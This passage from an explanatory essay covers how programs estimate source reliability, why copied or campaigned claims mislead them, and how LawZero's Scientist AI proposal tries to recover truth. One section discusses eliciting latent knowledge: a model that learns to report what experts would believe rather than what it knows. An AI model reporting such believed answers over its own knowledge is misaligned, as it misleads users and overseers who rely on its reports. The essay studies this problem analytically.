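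The program then sets each source's accuracy to the average probability of its answers. Source A gets 83%, the average of 94%, 94%, 100%, 32% and 94%. Source B gets 65% and source C gets 47%. In the next round, the sources' factors are about 24, 9 and 4, and the probability that Carey works at UC Irvine rises from 32% to 59%. The program has broken the tie correctly, although its input didn't identify the best source.

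If a question has only two possible answers, such as whether a pill works, then $n = 1$. Sources that are 80% accurate then fit the data exactly as well as sources that are 20% accurate, with every conclusion reversed. The starting figure of 80% selects the first reading, and it is an assumption about people of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer has to supply.

An example from Li and colleagues unintentionally shows the same thing. Three sources give the birthplaces of six politicians. Two list Kenya for Barack Obama and one lists Hawaii. Truth discovery chooses Hawaii over the majority answer because the source that lists it is more reliable. But the six answers alone can't show that this source is more reliable. The Hawaii source agrees with at least one other source about four of the six politicians. So does one of the Kenya sources, which also lists Maryland as George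 Washington's birthplace. If we swap these two sources, and swap Washington with Obama, the pattern of agreement is identical. We prefer the Hawaii source because we already know where the two presidents were born.

Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google applied these ideas to the web in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015). They used 2.8 billion simple facts, which programs had extracted from web pages, to estimate the accuracy of 119 million pages. Their model distinguished a page's mistakes from those the programs made when extracting facts. The scores measured something different from popularity. Of 15 well-known gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% on PageRank, Google's measure based on links between pages, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. The researchers also checked 100 sites with high accuracy scores by hand and judged 85 trustworthy.

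A supplement shop could score well on a measure of how accurate its statements are. Its address, prices and ingredients are correct, and so is "Nine out of ten users felt better". A program using this measure would count all of these in the shop's favour and give more weight to its claim about memory, the one statement the seller has a strong reason to misstate.

### Ten sources or one

The formula multiplies the factors together, which is valid only if each source reached its conclusion independently. Suppose a claim starts at even odds and ten independent sources, each right 70% of the time, all say it's true. Each source multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, so all ten bring the odds to about 4,800 to 1. If nine of them instead copied the tenth, the reader has evidence from only one source, and the odds are about 2.3 to 1.

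A reader usually doesn't know which case she is in, and even a slight suspicion of copying makes an enormous difference:

| Chance that all ten copy one source | Odds that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4,800 to 1 |
| 1% | 12 to 1 |
| 10% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 100% | 2.3 to 1 |

The drop is so steep because the sources' agreement is a sign of copying. Copies always agree, while ten independent sources of this quality all agree only about 3% of the time.

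In the example of the researchers' employers, Dong and colleagues add two sources that copy source C, one of them with an extra mistake. The majority is then wrong about three of the five researchers. If a program doesn't know about the copying, one round of the same calculation gives:

| Source | Answers that are right | Estimate without the copies | Estimate with the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 83% | 42% |
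| B | 60% | 65% | 22% |
| C | 40% | 47% | 98% |

The worst source now looks almost perfect, and the best one looks worse than a coin toss.

Shared mistakes can reveal that one source is copying another. Suppose two sources are each right 70% of the time and a question has ten equally likely wrong answers. If the sources work independently, they give the same wrong answer 0.9% of the time. If one always copies the other, they give the same wrong answer 30% of the time, which is 33 times as often. A shared right answer is much weaker evidence of copying, because it is only 1.4 times as likely when one source copies as when both work independently.

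But a program has to identify which answers are wrong before it can use this clue. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) points out that finding out what is true, in turn, depends critically on knowing who copied whom. Dong and colleagues warn that a program has to allow for copying from the first round. Otherwise a source with many copies wins the early votes, and the program then treats the mistakes that source shares with its copiers as shared truths.

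They tested their method on 877 online bookshops that listed the authors of 1,263 books, and checked the results against the covers of 100 books:

| Method | Books with the right authors |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71% |
| Weighting shops by accuracy | 79% |
| Allowing for copying | 83% |
| Both | 87% |

Accounting for copying between shops helped more than weighting shops by their accuracy. The shops that others copied most were unreliable, since a majority vote among the top ten was right only 58% of the time.

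Copying is relatively easy to detect among bookshops because a list of authors can be wrong in many ways. With a yes-or-no question, the two sources in the earlier example would share a wrong answer 9% of the time by chance, so copying makes a shared mistake only about three times as likely. A campaign that rewrites its message for every site also leaves less evidence of copying than a shop that copies a list. In 2015, *Knowledge-Based Trust* described copy detection across billions of web sources as an open problem.

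### Does one fact explain many claims?

LawZero's plan for Scientist AI relies on facts explaining what people say better than many separate motives do. When a bridge closes, for example, commuters complain, the council puts up a notice and a newspaper prints a map of the detour. The closure explains all three, which would otherwise each need a separate explanation. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume that, with enough data, facts about the world will usually be central to the most probable explanations of what people say. They add that facts must be consistent with each other, even though people can make contradictory claims.

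An organised campaign is also a single cause of many claims. If a company pays fifty bloggers to praise a pill, the payments explain the fifty posts as well as a pill that works would. The payments are also a fact about the world, so the assumption that good explanations will contain facts could hold fully in this case even if the pill were useless. The assumption doesn't guarantee that what people assert will be among those facts.

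A shared myth makes truth harder to recover even when nobody organises its spread. Bengio and colleagues argue that people's beliefs generally come from the state of the world. The belief that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, however, may come from a noise that sounds harmful and from other people who believe it. People who have never met and have no reason to lie then repeat it in many countries and languages, which is the same pattern a true fact would produce.

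We can tell these cases apart because a fact usually affects more than what people say. If the pill works, patients who take it do better on memory tests than those who take a dummy pill. If a campaign is behind the praise, there may be invoices, and the posts may appear in the same week. If knuckle-cracking caused arthritis, people who do it would have more arthritis. Scientist AI could use such evidence, but only if its data include it.

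Bengio and colleagues set aside the hardest cases with two conditions. They require the data to reveal more and more about how the world works as they accumulate, and they exclude data selected to steer the system, which may include some of the text that people plant on the web. They also treat intentions as unobservable, so the system can only estimate their probability. When either a good pill or a paid campaign could explain the records, an honest system should give a probability that reflects this uncertainty. That is less useful than knowing the truth, but much better than confidently repeating the campaign's claims.

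### What a model knows and what it reports

A similar problem arises inside the model. Even if a model has detected that a trial report is fake, its developers need a way to get that information into its output. In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues called this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. A model may contain information that people lack and still learn to give the answers people would believe.

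Suppose experts label 1,000 statements about pills as true or false, and developers train a model to give the same labels. The experts get 30 wrong because clever counterfeits deceived them. A model that knows and reports the truth will match the other 970 labels. A model that predicts what the experts would say can match all 1,000, so training favours it. If the experts had made no mistakes, the two models would have scored the same, and the developers couldn't have told from the training scores which one they had. The models would differ only later, when a counterfeit deceived the experts but not the model.

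Bengio and colleagues offer a partial answer with Scientist AI. Its users could ask whether the report is a fake, as well as what somebody would say about it. It also has to state the explanations from which it derives its slower answers, so an explanation that sounds good but doesn't support the conclusion would show up as a contradiction.

The words "the pill works" could still come to mean "experts would accept that the pill works". Bengio and colleagues expect training to discourage such hidden meanings because they complicate the system's account of the world. The hidden meanings must also fit measurements, translations and contradictions, as well as the original claim. This argument is good where measurements show the experts to be wrong. But if nobody has measured anything, the experts' beliefs may be consistent with one another, and a system that learned to report them would pass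 every test of consistency.

They accept that the problem isn't fully solved, because the network could contain knowledge that is never expressed in words. Their safety theorem doesn't require a full solution, but someone who wants to know whether the pill works needs that knowledge.

### What could break the tie

Outside evidence can help a reader estimate how often sellers' praise is true, even when a million more product pages wouldn't. In the example of sellers who praise 60% of all pills, the pages alone leave the chance that a praised pill works anywhere from 0% to 100%. If a laboratory picks 30 praised pills at random, runs a proper trial of each, and finds that 10 work, that chance is probably between about 20% and 50%. The reader also learns that roughly half of all sellers would praise anything, so she knows how far to trust the thousands of pages about untested pills.

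The pills sent to the laboratory have to be chosen at random. If sellers could choose them, they would send the good ones, and the reader would have to guess at motives again.

*Knowledge-Based Trust* gives some evidence that known facts help in practice. Its standard method began by assuming that every site was 80% accurate. When the researchers instead used Freebase, a public database of facts, to set the starting values, the average squared error of one version fell from 0.105 to 0.054. They also used Freebase to judge which facts were true when scoring the results, so the drop in error may overstate the benefit.

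Once a computer has checked a proof, the motive of the person who wrote it no longer matters. This works for mathematics and for some claims about software, but a seller's record in mathematics would be little evidence of whether they sell pills honestly.

We can test claims about the future against what happens. A weather forecaster who says that rain is 90% likely finds out the next day whether it rained, and a few hundred forecasts show how accurate the forecaster is. If a seller promises that a pill will prevent memory loss in thirty years, the buyer can't check the claim until it's too late. Bengio and colleagues would let Scientist AI learn from what happens after its predictions, but only by adding it as new records for a later round of training, never by using it as a reward.

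Known incentives can help even when nobody has tested the pills. Suppose pharmacists on a fixed salary review the same range of pills and recommend 20% of them. If they gain nothing from a recommendation and can tell which pills work, then about 20% of pills work. The equation for the sellers then gives $0.2 + 0.8g = 0.6$, so half of the sellers are greedy. This method requires the least of the four, only a second group of speakers with different motives. It is also the easiest to get wrong, because a pharmacist may have shares in the company or may have learned about the pill from the seller's page.
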